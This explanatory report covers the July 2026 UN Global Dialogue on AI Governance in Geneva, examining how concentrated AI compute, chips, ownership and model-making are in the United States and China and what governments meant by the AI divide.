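# Compute concentration and the AI divide at the July 2026 UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

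## The Geneva meeting and the terms of the debate

On 6 and 7 July 2026, the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum on artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, in Geneva. Developing countries and middle powers objected that very few countries control the technology. Saudi Arabia's communications minister said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI, and asked whether the UN accepted that future for its more than 190 members. Algeria's minister warned against a split between those who design AI and those who merely consume it. Both speeches are in *Setting the Scene*, the UN's unofficial, automatically generated transcript of the opening session.

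The Saudi minister did not name the two countries, which are the United States and China. The 90% figure is the sum of their shares (75% and 15%) in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Those shares cover only the 500 largest known computing clusters.

### Compute, chips and models

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as the American company Nvidia's graphics processors. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres and connect them into clusters that work on a single task. A cluster also needs cooling, a large and steady supply of electricity, and staff who can keep it running.

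The AI models at issue in Geneva are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, software feeds a model text, images or code, has it predict a missing piece, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Developers repeat this step across enormous collections of data. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

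Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. The chips work through the model's parameters again for each word or part of a word in an answer. A single answer needs little compute, but a country that puts AI into its schools, clinics and tax offices needs compute for as long as they use it. The compute needed per answer has also grown, because developers now get better results by letting a model calculate for longer before it replies. The United Nations panel counts this technique among the drivers of recent progress.

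A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training one takes compute, data and engineers on a scale only a handful of firms have reached. The panel adds that access to existing frontier models is becoming important for building the next generation, which favours whoever is already ahead.

The owner of a proprietary model keeps its trained parameters private, and customers send requests over the internet to machines run by the owner or a cloud company. Anyone can download, run and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The panel rates outsiders' control over a proprietary model as "none" and over an open-weight model as "medium", because they can change an open-weight model but cannot reproduce it without the training data and other details of how it was trained. The panel reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also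 publish some of the components needed to rebuild them, but many speakers in Geneva used it for open-weight models as well. China's industry minister applied it to DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families known mainly for their downloadable weights.

Suppose a health ministry in a country with no large data centre wants a system that summarises clinic notes in a local language. It can pay a foreign company for each request to a proprietary model. This requires no chips at home, but the notes leave the country, and the company sets the price and can end the service. Alternatively, the ministry can download an open-weight model and adapt it. Nobody can then take the model back, and the notes can stay in the country if it has machines to run the model. Otherwise, the ministry has to rent chips in a foreign cloud or import them, and it depends on the hardware's owner or maker instead of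 the model's owner. Small open-weight models largely avoid this dependence because they run on ordinary computers. It is a bigger problem for more capable models and for use on a national scale.

### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

The Dialogue goes back to September 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on non-military digital technology. Governments agreed in the Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on how to govern it. They also agreed that bringing countries into the digital economy on fair terms required addressing "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The ministers in Geneva who complained about concentration were raising a problem the Assembly had already acknowledged.

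Settling the terms took another eleven months. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), makes the Dialogue a yearly meeting of up to two days, held beside existing UN conferences and alternating between Geneva and New York. It lists seven subjects:

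- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing in developing countries;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- interoperability, meaning the ability of different countries' AI rules to work together;
- human rights;
- how transparent AI systems are, who is accountable for them and how people oversee them;
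- AI models, data and software that developers share openly.

The list covers compute under the second subject, as something that developing countries lack and that others might help them build. It does not name concentration. Many speakers raised the dominance of two countries, but the mandate focuses the discussion on assistance for those without compute rather than on the conduct of those who have it.

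The UN formally launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in New York, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Consultations began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Participants already differed on the main purpose of AI governance before the Geneva meeting opened. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, the UN's term for help with skills, institutions and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first.

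Under the resolution, each Dialogue has two chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. In 2026 they were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN. They grouped the seven subjects into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows a tight two-day schedule. The first day had the opening, the scientific panel's presentation, speeches by governments and others, and two thematic discussions. The second had the other two thematic discussions, a session on existing governance initiatives, more government speeches and a closing session called "Dialogue of Dialogues". The thematic discussions ran in simultaneous pairs, so a lone delegate who attended the session on AI divides missed the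 one on AI's economic and social implications.

Member states had three minutes each to speak, while heads of state or government and speakers for groups had five. The microphone then switched off automatically. The foreign minister of the Republic of the Congo was cut off in the middle of a sentence about global consensus. In the United Nations transcript, the statement for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, also breaks off partway through the last of its four proposals. Because of the time limits, much of what governments put on record in Geneva outlines their positions with little supporting argument.

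### What the Dialogue can and cannot do

The Dialogue is a forum with a mandate to discuss international cooperation, share practices and lessons, and make open discussion easier. It cannot force companies to sell chips, governments to lift restrictions, or anyone to contribute money. Even the General Assembly, which created it, can mostly only recommend action to states. The resolution gives the Dialogue no budget of its own. The secretariat works within existing UN resources, and states, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily.

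The Dialogue's written outcome is a non-binding Co-Chairs' Summary, which the two chairs draft. At a press briefing on the first day, a reporter asked whether to expect anything concrete, such as a joint statement. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López pointed to the summary and to an "AI Partnership Hub", a voluntary platform on which governments and organisations list projects already under way.

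Military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate. This is a significant gap because civilian and military systems share the same hardware. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening session that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. A government that withholds advanced chips for military security can therefore argue that its reasons are outside the Dialogue's scope. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a commentary from the London think tank written soon after the resolution passed, called the new bodies "mostly powerless" and raised the same problem of technology with both civilian and military uses. It still saw value in them because norms that emerge from such meetings can have influence without being binding.

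The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat more demanding task. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page names its chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Governments would negotiate this text, unlike the Geneva summary, but it would not be a treaty.

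The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), places the review at the same time as the May meeting, but the Compact schedules it for the Assembly's 82nd session, which does not open until September 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

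### Who came

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil-society project on digital policy, gives the official attendance as more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. The UN's technology envoy told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered and that over 170 countries were present, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The summary's figures are preferable because the chairs issued them after the event and the UN's own page also gives the count of 163.

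All 193 UN member states had the right to attend, but at least 30 stayed away. The number may be slightly higher, because the 163 that sent delegations may include observers that are not UN members. Tanner and colleagues nevertheless write that all 193 member states took part, and Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together. On the first day, Ambassador Tammsaar reminded reporters that the UN has 193 members, said "we are not yet there" and hoped to bring in the remaining countries in 2027.

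Both countries at the centre of the complaint took part, but at different levels. China sent its minister of industry and information technology. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at working level, with a speech by a senior adviser from the White House science and technology office.

### The Scientific Panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose report supplied many of the facts that speakers in Geneva used. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. No nationality may have more than two seats, so the United States and China together hold four of the 40, a far smaller share than they have of the industry. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria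 Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

The Panel's mandate rules out policy recommendations. Its job is to assess existing research, so its figures on compute are only as good as the measurements others have made. The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. The members affirm broad agreement with the findings but do not each endorse every point. Ressa described the report to the delegates as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

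### Developing countries, LDCs and middle powers

The countries that objected to concentration in Geneva differ widely, and labels such as "developing country" and "Global South" hide some of the differences. The UN has no single binding definition of a developing country. In its negotiations the term mostly follows membership of the Group of 77, which now has more than 130 members and which many speakers also called the Global South. Its members range from Lesotho to Saudi Arabia, whose minister deplored the hold of two countries on compute and also described plans for 6 gigawatts of capacity at home. The group negotiates as "the Group of 77 and China". Uruguay's representative told the Dialogue on its behalf that computing infrastructure was still "highly concentrated", though China is one of the two countries where most of it is located.

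Least developed countries (LDCs), by contrast, are an official UN category. The UN admits countries on three criteria (low income, weak health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks) and reviews the list every three years. Lesotho, Senegal and Zambia are on it. Many LDCs have unreliable electricity and slow or costly internet connections as well as a shortage of AI chips, and a computing cluster would be of little use until the electricity and connections improve.

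A middle power is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that is not a leading AI power. There is no official list, and the term overlaps with the other two, since middle powers include developing countries such as Brazil and India and rich ones such as the United Kingdom. Such countries can often afford some compute of their own, and they worry more often about having to run it on terms set in Washington or Beijing than about having none.

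## How concentrated chips, computing power and investment are

Saudi Arabia's minister measured concentration by where the machines are located. Other measures are who owns them, who designs and makes their chips, and who develops the models people use. The United States leads on all of these except chip manufacturing, but the size of its lead and China's position vary widely from one measure to another.

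The measures diverge because AI companies work across borders. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each country, which elements its companies are active in and which take place on its soil. Swiss companies are active in nine elements, but only one of these takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one, while four take place in Vietnam, including contract assembly and testing of chips. According to Liu and Turobov, neither kind of link is enough by itself to give a government control.

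### Where the computing power stands

The Scientific Panel's shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Several of these researchers work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. They searched the web, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers for systems that used AI chips and stood on a single campus. They included only systems that, when they began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at that time.

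The search produced 825 entries. The researchers removed systems that were too small, only planned, poorly documented or possibly listed twice, which left 470. The country shares describe those 470 systems as of March 2025, so the Panel's reference to the 500 largest known clusters is approximate.

The more serious limitation is that the dataset captures only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate, because companies often keep their clusters secret or publicise only the largest. Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of the capacity of Amazon's cloud business and none of Apple's. It includes less than 4% of the chips Google designs for its own use and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for sale in China.

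Such gaps would distort the country shares if they hid much more of one country's capacity than another's. To check, the researchers compared their Chinese total with an outside estimate of all computing power in China. They had captured 10–20% of it, about the same share as worldwide. They therefore consider the distribution broadly representative, but warn that adding a single large system could change it significantly. In their data, China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%. They do not know whether the peak was real or came from patchy data.

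The size of the American lead also depends on the unit used. AI chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. At 16-bit precision, which the country shares are based on, American systems had about five times the computing power of Chinese ones. Pilz and colleagues also give totals in "H100-equivalents", which compare each system's performance at the lowest precision its chips support with that of Nvidia's H100 chip. On that measure, American systems had nearly eight times as much computing power.

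The Panel's figures leave 10% for all other countries. That is an average of about 0.05% for each of the other 191 UN members, and the United States has more than 1,400 times that average. The European Union's systems had between 4% and 5% of the total, nearly half of that 10%. The remaining 164 UN members, including India, Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and all the least developed countries, had the other 5% or so.

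Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips built by the American company xAI, had more computing power than the combined total of all the systems in the dataset from the 191 countries other than the United States and China. It could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision, compared with about 1.2 × 10²⁰ for those systems. It also had slightly more computing power than all the recorded systems in China combined.

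These figures were already out of date when ministers quoted them. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, capacity in December 2026 is about eight times what it was in March 2025, and most of the machines now running were built after Pilz and colleagues collected their data.

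A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method. It draws on a database, launched on 27 October 2026, that tracks AI chips through customs records and adds China's domestic production. By this estimate, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, nearly twice the share in the Panel's report.

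Customs records are better evidence of the world total than public announcements, because they also include chips whose buyers never publicise them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database, explains that the method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The report puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the United States is still pulling ahead. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because export controls limit what it can buy and it relies more on weaker chips.

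The figure of 90% for the combined US and Chinese share of the world's compute therefore looks somewhat too high. The newer figures add up to 82%, with China five percentage points lower than in the Panel's report and the United States three points lower. The minister's complaint would be just as strong if it mentioned only the United States.

Counting data centres makes computing power look much more evenly spread than it is, because a small facility that stores company records counts the same as a campus with 200,000 AI chips. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites a count by the credit insurer Allianz Trade in which the United States has 45% of the world's data centres.

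### Who owns the machines

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their machines are in many countries, so a new data centre can increase both the host country's share of the world's computing power and the share that American companies own.

Chinese companies own a much smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025 excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by then, about a third of all the compute in the country, though the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the middle estimate is right, counting smuggled chips raises China's share to between 7% and 8%.

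Civil society groups have claimed that American and Chinese firms control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The figures above do not establish this, since the five American companies and the Chinese owners together account for about 76%. The two countries' true total is higher because other American companies, including xAI, also own large clusters, but how much higher is unclear. The 90% in the Panel's figures refers to where the machines are located, regardless of who owns them.

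"Control" is also ambiguous. A company may own the building, own the chips or sell access to them, and a government may have legal power over any of these companies. The United Nations panel cites *AI compute sovereignty* (2025), by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu. The paper examines control of infrastructure at three levels: the territory, the cloud provider and the maker of the chips. A country can be strong at one level and entirely dependent on foreign suppliers at another.

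Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train and run them on. They rent them, usually from the large cloud companies. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Renting gives developers without their own data centres a way to compete, and a company in Nairobi or São Paulo could in principle do the same. But the owner decides whom to serve first when chips are scarce.

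### Who designs and makes the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The first four are American. Huawei is Chinese, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

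Manufacturing is the one measure on which the United States does not lead. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, printing the finest circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United Nations panel reports that at each of these steps (chip design, leading-edge manufacturing and lithography machines), a single company has 80% or more of the world market. The three largest suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, together have over 60% of that market.

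The Netherlands and Taiwan account for little of the computing power counted in the figures, but American and Chinese companies could not easily do without them. Epoch AI modelled a disruption to chip supplies from Taiwan or a breakdown in trade between the United States and China, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks as the United States.

Asia looks even stronger in trade statistics. It supplies 65% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, with China at 18% and Taiwan at 12%, according to Allianz Trade figures reported by Insurance Business. This category was worth $3.8 trillion in 2025. Because it includes ordinary semiconductors and networking equipment, the figures show who takes part in the electronics trade but are little guide to who could supply a frontier cluster.

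Chip supply matters more over time than the other measures suggest. A country whose supplier stops selling can keep using the chips it has, but if world capacity keeps doubling every seven months, its share would fall to half its former level after seven months and an eighth after 21. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could use its control over chip supply in this way if foreign projects began to threaten its lead.

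### Who makes the models

China produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025 with some 10–15% of the computing power. The United Nations panel, using Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, counts 59 such models from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Companies developed 91% of these models, so governments and universities had little direct say in what went into them.

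A count of models gives each release the same weight, however capable or widely used it is. The gap in revenue is wider. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Epoch AI. But revenue understates the reach of Chinese developers, because people who run an open-weight model such as Qwen on their own machines may pay the developer nothing.

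The table compares the available shares for the two countries. The ownership row counts only five American companies, so it understates the American share and overstates the remainder.

| What is measured | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Destination of AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
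| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | at most 24% |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

### Malaysia on the four measures

Malaysia shows how far the measures can diverge within one country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. That forecast was part of an argument against a US chip export rule that the US government has since withdrawn. Still, it shows that Malaysia counts as one of the winners of the AI boom when measured by where data centres are located.

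When a foreign cloud company opens a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia's share of the world's compute, counted by location, rises even though no Malaysian company or ministry has gained a chip. Foreign companies own much of Malaysia's new capacity, and the advanced chips inside are mostly American designs made in Taiwan. Malaysia's share of model-making is very small at best, since all the countries outside the United States and China together produced only 13 notable models in 2025.

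Hosting still has some value. Malaysia can tax the operators, set conditions for land, water and electricity, and apply its own laws to what happens on the site, but it does not automatically get to use the machines. Pilz and colleagues note that many AI supercomputers serve customers through the cloud, so the users may be anywhere. A Malaysian hospital may have to rent computing time on much the same terms as a hospital abroad.

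Even the location of the chips can be uncertain. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with smugglers sending more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia to China. If they did, counting only deliveries to Malaysia would overstate the computing power there.

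### Who uses AI

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. The United Nations panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that the Global South lags far behind richer countries in adoption.

A country can still use a great deal of AI without significant compute of its own. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the session on AI divides that xAI provides free AI tutors to pupils in the country's state schools under an agreement with Elon Musk. He also said that a telemedicine service using AI had handled 1.6 million consultations in its first six months, according to the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*, an unofficial transcript. These are the government's own figures and they don't measure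 results, but they do show how quickly a small country can adopt foreign technology across its public services.

Growth of this kind does not reduce concentration on any of the four measures. Each new school or clinic adds to the work done on the suppliers' machines and, where the service is not free, to the revenue that pays for more machines. The United States presented adoption more favourably. Its speech in Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth, Tanner and colleagues report. On that view, countries' ability to use good AI matters more than where the chips are. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme raised a difficulty with this in the United Nations session. He said AI is already entering countries through government purchasing and outside vendors faster than their institutions can keep up.

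### Where the investment goes

Investment figures give some idea of where computing power will be in a few years. Guterres told the opening session that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison, according to the United Nations transcript.

The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, put spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at close to $800 billion. That would be an increase of about 60% in a year from Guterres's figure, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. Two economies host most of the investment. The UNCTAD head also told the delegates that 100 companies carry out 40% of the world's corporate research, and that poorer countries receive 10% of strategic investment.

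These numbers measure different things and cannot be added together. The infrastructure spending is for one year, whereas the shares of computing power reflect capacity built up over several. The research figure covers companies wherever they operate and is not limited to AI. The 10% of strategic investment happens to match the share of computing power that the Panel's figures leave for countries other than the United States and China, but those countries include rich ones such as Germany and Japan. Still, the figures together suggest that most data centres built in the coming years will be in the same places as today's.

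Most governments cannot afford to build a leading computing system. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the chips and other hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion in March 2025, and that the cost of leading systems had been almost doubling every year. If the trend held, the leading system of mid-2026 would cost about $14 billion, not including the building and its power supply.

Where data centres are built depends only partly on money. A site also needs reliable power, water for cooling, bandwidth and skilled staff. If any one of these is missing, investment goes elsewhere, because having more of the others cannot make up for it.

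Colossus, for example, needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. Suppose a country offered such a project free land and low taxes, but its grid failed a tenth of the time. Over a year, the outages would be equivalent to leaving $700 million of the project's $7 billion of hardware switched off. The owner would find it hard to make up the loss later, because the performance of each chip in the leading systems had been improving by about 60% a year and competitors would soon have better ones. An investor who can choose among sites in many countries has little reason to accept this, so the country gets no data centre even though it has three of the four things it needs.

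Similarly, aid for one input may achieve nothing until the others are in place. El Salvador had a small version of this problem when it gave pupils more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets. Ulloa told the United Nations session that in mountainous areas with poor connections, children who could not get online used their new laptops to play solitaire.

Shortages of dependable electricity, good connections and trained engineers explain less about the position of rich countries than about that of many poor ones. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan have all of these and were once prominent in supercomputing, yet Pilz and colleagues find that they now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. The researchers attribute the American lead mainly to companies that already dominated cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, before the boom in AI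 models, so they had the customers and the money to buy chips on a large scale. Investment in the United States has continued even though the country is struggling to add enough power for its new data centres.

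## What governments meant by the AI divide

Speakers in Geneva used "AI divide" to mean three different gaps between countries, often in the same speech. The first is in access to AI tools, which a school or clinic can use only if it has the connection, devices and money. The second is in the capacity to build AI systems or adapt foreign ones, which takes engineers and data as well as compute. The third is in influence over how AI develops, including which languages developers cover, what safeguards they build in and who writes the technical standards.

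A country can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. El Salvador's free AI tutors give pupils access to a product that xAI designed and runs. Estonia went a little further. Its president, Alar Karis, said in a parallel session that Estonia was too small to build its own platform, so it worked with OpenAI and Google on a special version for its schools, which discusses questions with pupils instead of simply giving them the answers (United Nations, *AI opportunities and implications*, unofficial transcript). Estonia doesn't own the compute behind the product, but it has some influence over it for as long as the two companies cooperate.

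Access to AI can be dangerous without the capacity to adapt it. The United Nations panel gives examples from machine translation of Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and has changed antibiotics to insecticides in text telling patients what they had received intravenously. A clinic with a phone and a signal has access to this software, but it may have no way to find and correct the errors, and it has little say in whether the developer tests it in Tigrinya.

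### Access, adoption and influence

The Panel describes the AI divide as a gap in both access to AI and the capacity to influence how it develops, and calls a definition based on access alone incomplete. That capacity consists of infrastructure, talent, and governments' ability to understand and regulate the technology. The United Nations report cites UNCTAD's finding that 118 countries, about six in ten UN members, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

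The Panel nearly equates capacity with influence because it thinks capacity leads to influence. Countries that cannot run or test AI themselves risk losing the chance to help develop it and shape its standards. Pakistan's minister went further, saying the divide was about who can shape the rules, standards and infrastructure, and not about access to tools at all. António Guterres gave a reason to act quickly when the Panel's report came out, warning that governments and citizens lose influence over the outcome for as long as the technology advances without common rules (UN News, 2026).

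Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), distinguished between an access divide and an adoption divide at the United Nations session on AI divides. His access divide includes affordable compute and skills, so a country where everyone has a chatbot could still lack access. The adoption divide concerns countries where AI arrives before institutions are ready to use it safely. A country short of access needs more AI, while one with an adoption problem may need to slow its purchases until its ministries can manage them.

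Access alone also does little for an economy. The United Nations panel describes a sequence in which organisations gain access to AI, then adopt it by changing how they work, and its use then spreads across firms and regions. Economic results come only at the end. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because an existing care network made sure patients received treatment.

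If the benefits go mainly to countries that already have such networks, AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. UNDP warned of such a "great divergence" in December 2025, according to Reuters' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor states, UN report warns* (2025). Philip Schellekens, one of its chief economists, said that inequality between countries could start rising again after 50 years of convergence.

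The Co-Chairs' Summary adopted the wider meaning of the divide. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a short account from the UN's technology office (ODET), the chairs saw emerging agreement that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone". They listed gaps in infrastructure, connectivity, compute, data, skills and institutions without ranking them, although governments in Geneva had disagreed about which matters most.

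### Whether compute is the main barrier

The argument that compute is what holds poor countries back has four premises:

- poor countries have very little compute;
- building AI, adapting it and running it on a national scale all take compute;
- compute is harder to obtain than the other things these countries need, such as data and skills;
- the market will not bring compute to them unprompted.

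If all four claims are true, the most useful help is chips, data centres or computing time. The United Nations session on AI divides produced evidence on each claim.

Poor countries have little compute, since all countries outside the United States and China together have only 10–18% of the world's total. Katharina Frey, who runs a network that connects researchers with computing centres, gave an example of how this shortage affects research. Researchers at Data Science Africa were developing AI weather forecasts for farmers. They had the expertise and a use for the results, but not enough compute. The network linked them to Swiss supercomputing centres, and a research collaboration followed.

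How much compute a country needs depends on what it wants to build. Adapting a small model to a local language or crop takes far less compute than training a frontier model. Gabon's digital economy minister told the parallel United Nations session that low- and middle-income countries cannot even aspire to do AI the way the largest economies do, and saw more promise in smaller systems adapted to local needs. Bangladesh asked for investment in lightweight models.

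Lesotho's deputy minister told the United Nations session that the country had found data to be the main barrier, although most people would name compute. Most public-sector data is fragmented or unstructured. If one district keeps its patient records on paper and another keeps them in a spreadsheet with different categories, the health ministry has little to train or test a model on, however many chips it can rent. Lesotho proposed a common international framework for handling such data, partly because joining the records with software does not guarantee that anyone will trust the result.

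The deputy minister named skills as the next barrier, and said more basic things were missing too. The network covers all of Lesotho, but only half the people have internet access, and some walk long distances to charge a phone.

Lesotho also expected the market to solve the compute problem. The deputy minister argued that once data and skills were in place, demand for AI would grow and "the demand will make compute available". This may well be true of rented compute, because cloud companies have an incentive to sell computing time to a ministry that can pay. Demand is less likely to bring data centres to Lesotho. The acting head of UNCTAD said in the same discussion that memory chips were sold out through 2027, so a small new buyer has to compete for hardware with the world's largest companies. The poorer countries' share of investment in strategic sectors such as AI and chips is also half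 their share in other industries.

Skilled people can also leave while they wait for compute. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Scientific Panel who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria, told the session that African countries must plan for researchers to move abroad and find ways for them to contribute from there. The United Nations report lists the ability to keep talent among the things that countries without their own AI infrastructure risk losing. If specialists leave for lack of compute, some of it has to come early, or too few of them will remain to create the demand Lesotho is counting on.

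South Africa and Lesotho both wanted the basic foundations of a digital economy, which many countries still lack, although their priorities appeared to be opposite. South Africa's deputy minister put infrastructure first, skills second, and access to data, computing resources and innovation opportunities third. The infrastructure included broadband and reliable electricity as well as computing. Neither government asked for AI chips ahead of these foundations.

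The Philippines listed several barriers without ranking them: connectivity, compute, data, expertise, research, finance and institutions. Its representative said that countries still building these could fall further behind "not because of lack of ambition, but because of unequal starting conditions". If countries with mature digital systems gain more from each new AI tool, a poorer country can follow all the advice it receives and still lose ground. Giving all developing countries the same help would then not be enough, because those that start furthest behind would need more.

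Egypt's representative argued that looking for one main barrier is usually a mistake because gaps in infrastructure, skills and institutions compound one another. Donors, the representative said, should therefore plan finance, training and access to markets together instead of funding them separately. The representative asked the Dialogue to judge each proposal by whether it leads people from access to real participation, and said that training that leads nowhere is only "a credential". Egypt had paired its own retraining scheme with a freelancing platform and a tax law for freelancers so that graduates could earn money from their new skills, but the representative did not say how many had done so.

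Egypt's account fits the examples best. A lack of compute held back the weather researchers, a lack of data holds back Lesotho's public services, and poor connections held back pupils in El Salvador's mountains. When a project needs compute, data and connectivity, the main barrier is whichever is scarcest locally, so a programme that supplies the same thing everywhere will often supply the wrong one. The case for supplying compute is strongest when a country wants influence over frontier AI.

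### What training leaves unchanged

International organisations often respond to the divide with training, and they usually report how many people it reached. UNESCO's director-general told the United Nations session that the agency's programmes and tools had reached more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial officials. The ASEAN Foundation, which works across Southeast Asia, said its AI programme had reached 8 million people. Neither speaker gave figures for what people did with the training afterwards. The Scientific Panel criticises this practice, saying that standard measures of capacity count investments, courses and institutions but do not show whether people's abilities grow or whether their surroundings let them use those abilities.

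A Philippine organisation that had trained over 400,000 people made the most direct criticism of training as a remedy. Its speaker said that there was rarely a shortage of trainees, but that local governments then had AI-literate people and no budget to hire them or use their skills. The trainees' communities were also still absent when others wrote standards and data-sharing rules, and the speaker added that "no volume of training changes who owns the infrastructure AI runs on". The speaker wanted the chairs to tie training to jobs and government purchasing, give these communities a formal role in setting standards, and treat access to compute and data as part of capacity-building.

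A government can fix the lack of jobs itself by budgeting for posts as well as training courses, but neither changes who owns the infrastructure. Training still helps with adoption. The United Nations panel reports that a lack of knowledge and skills is the most common reason teachers give for not using AI.

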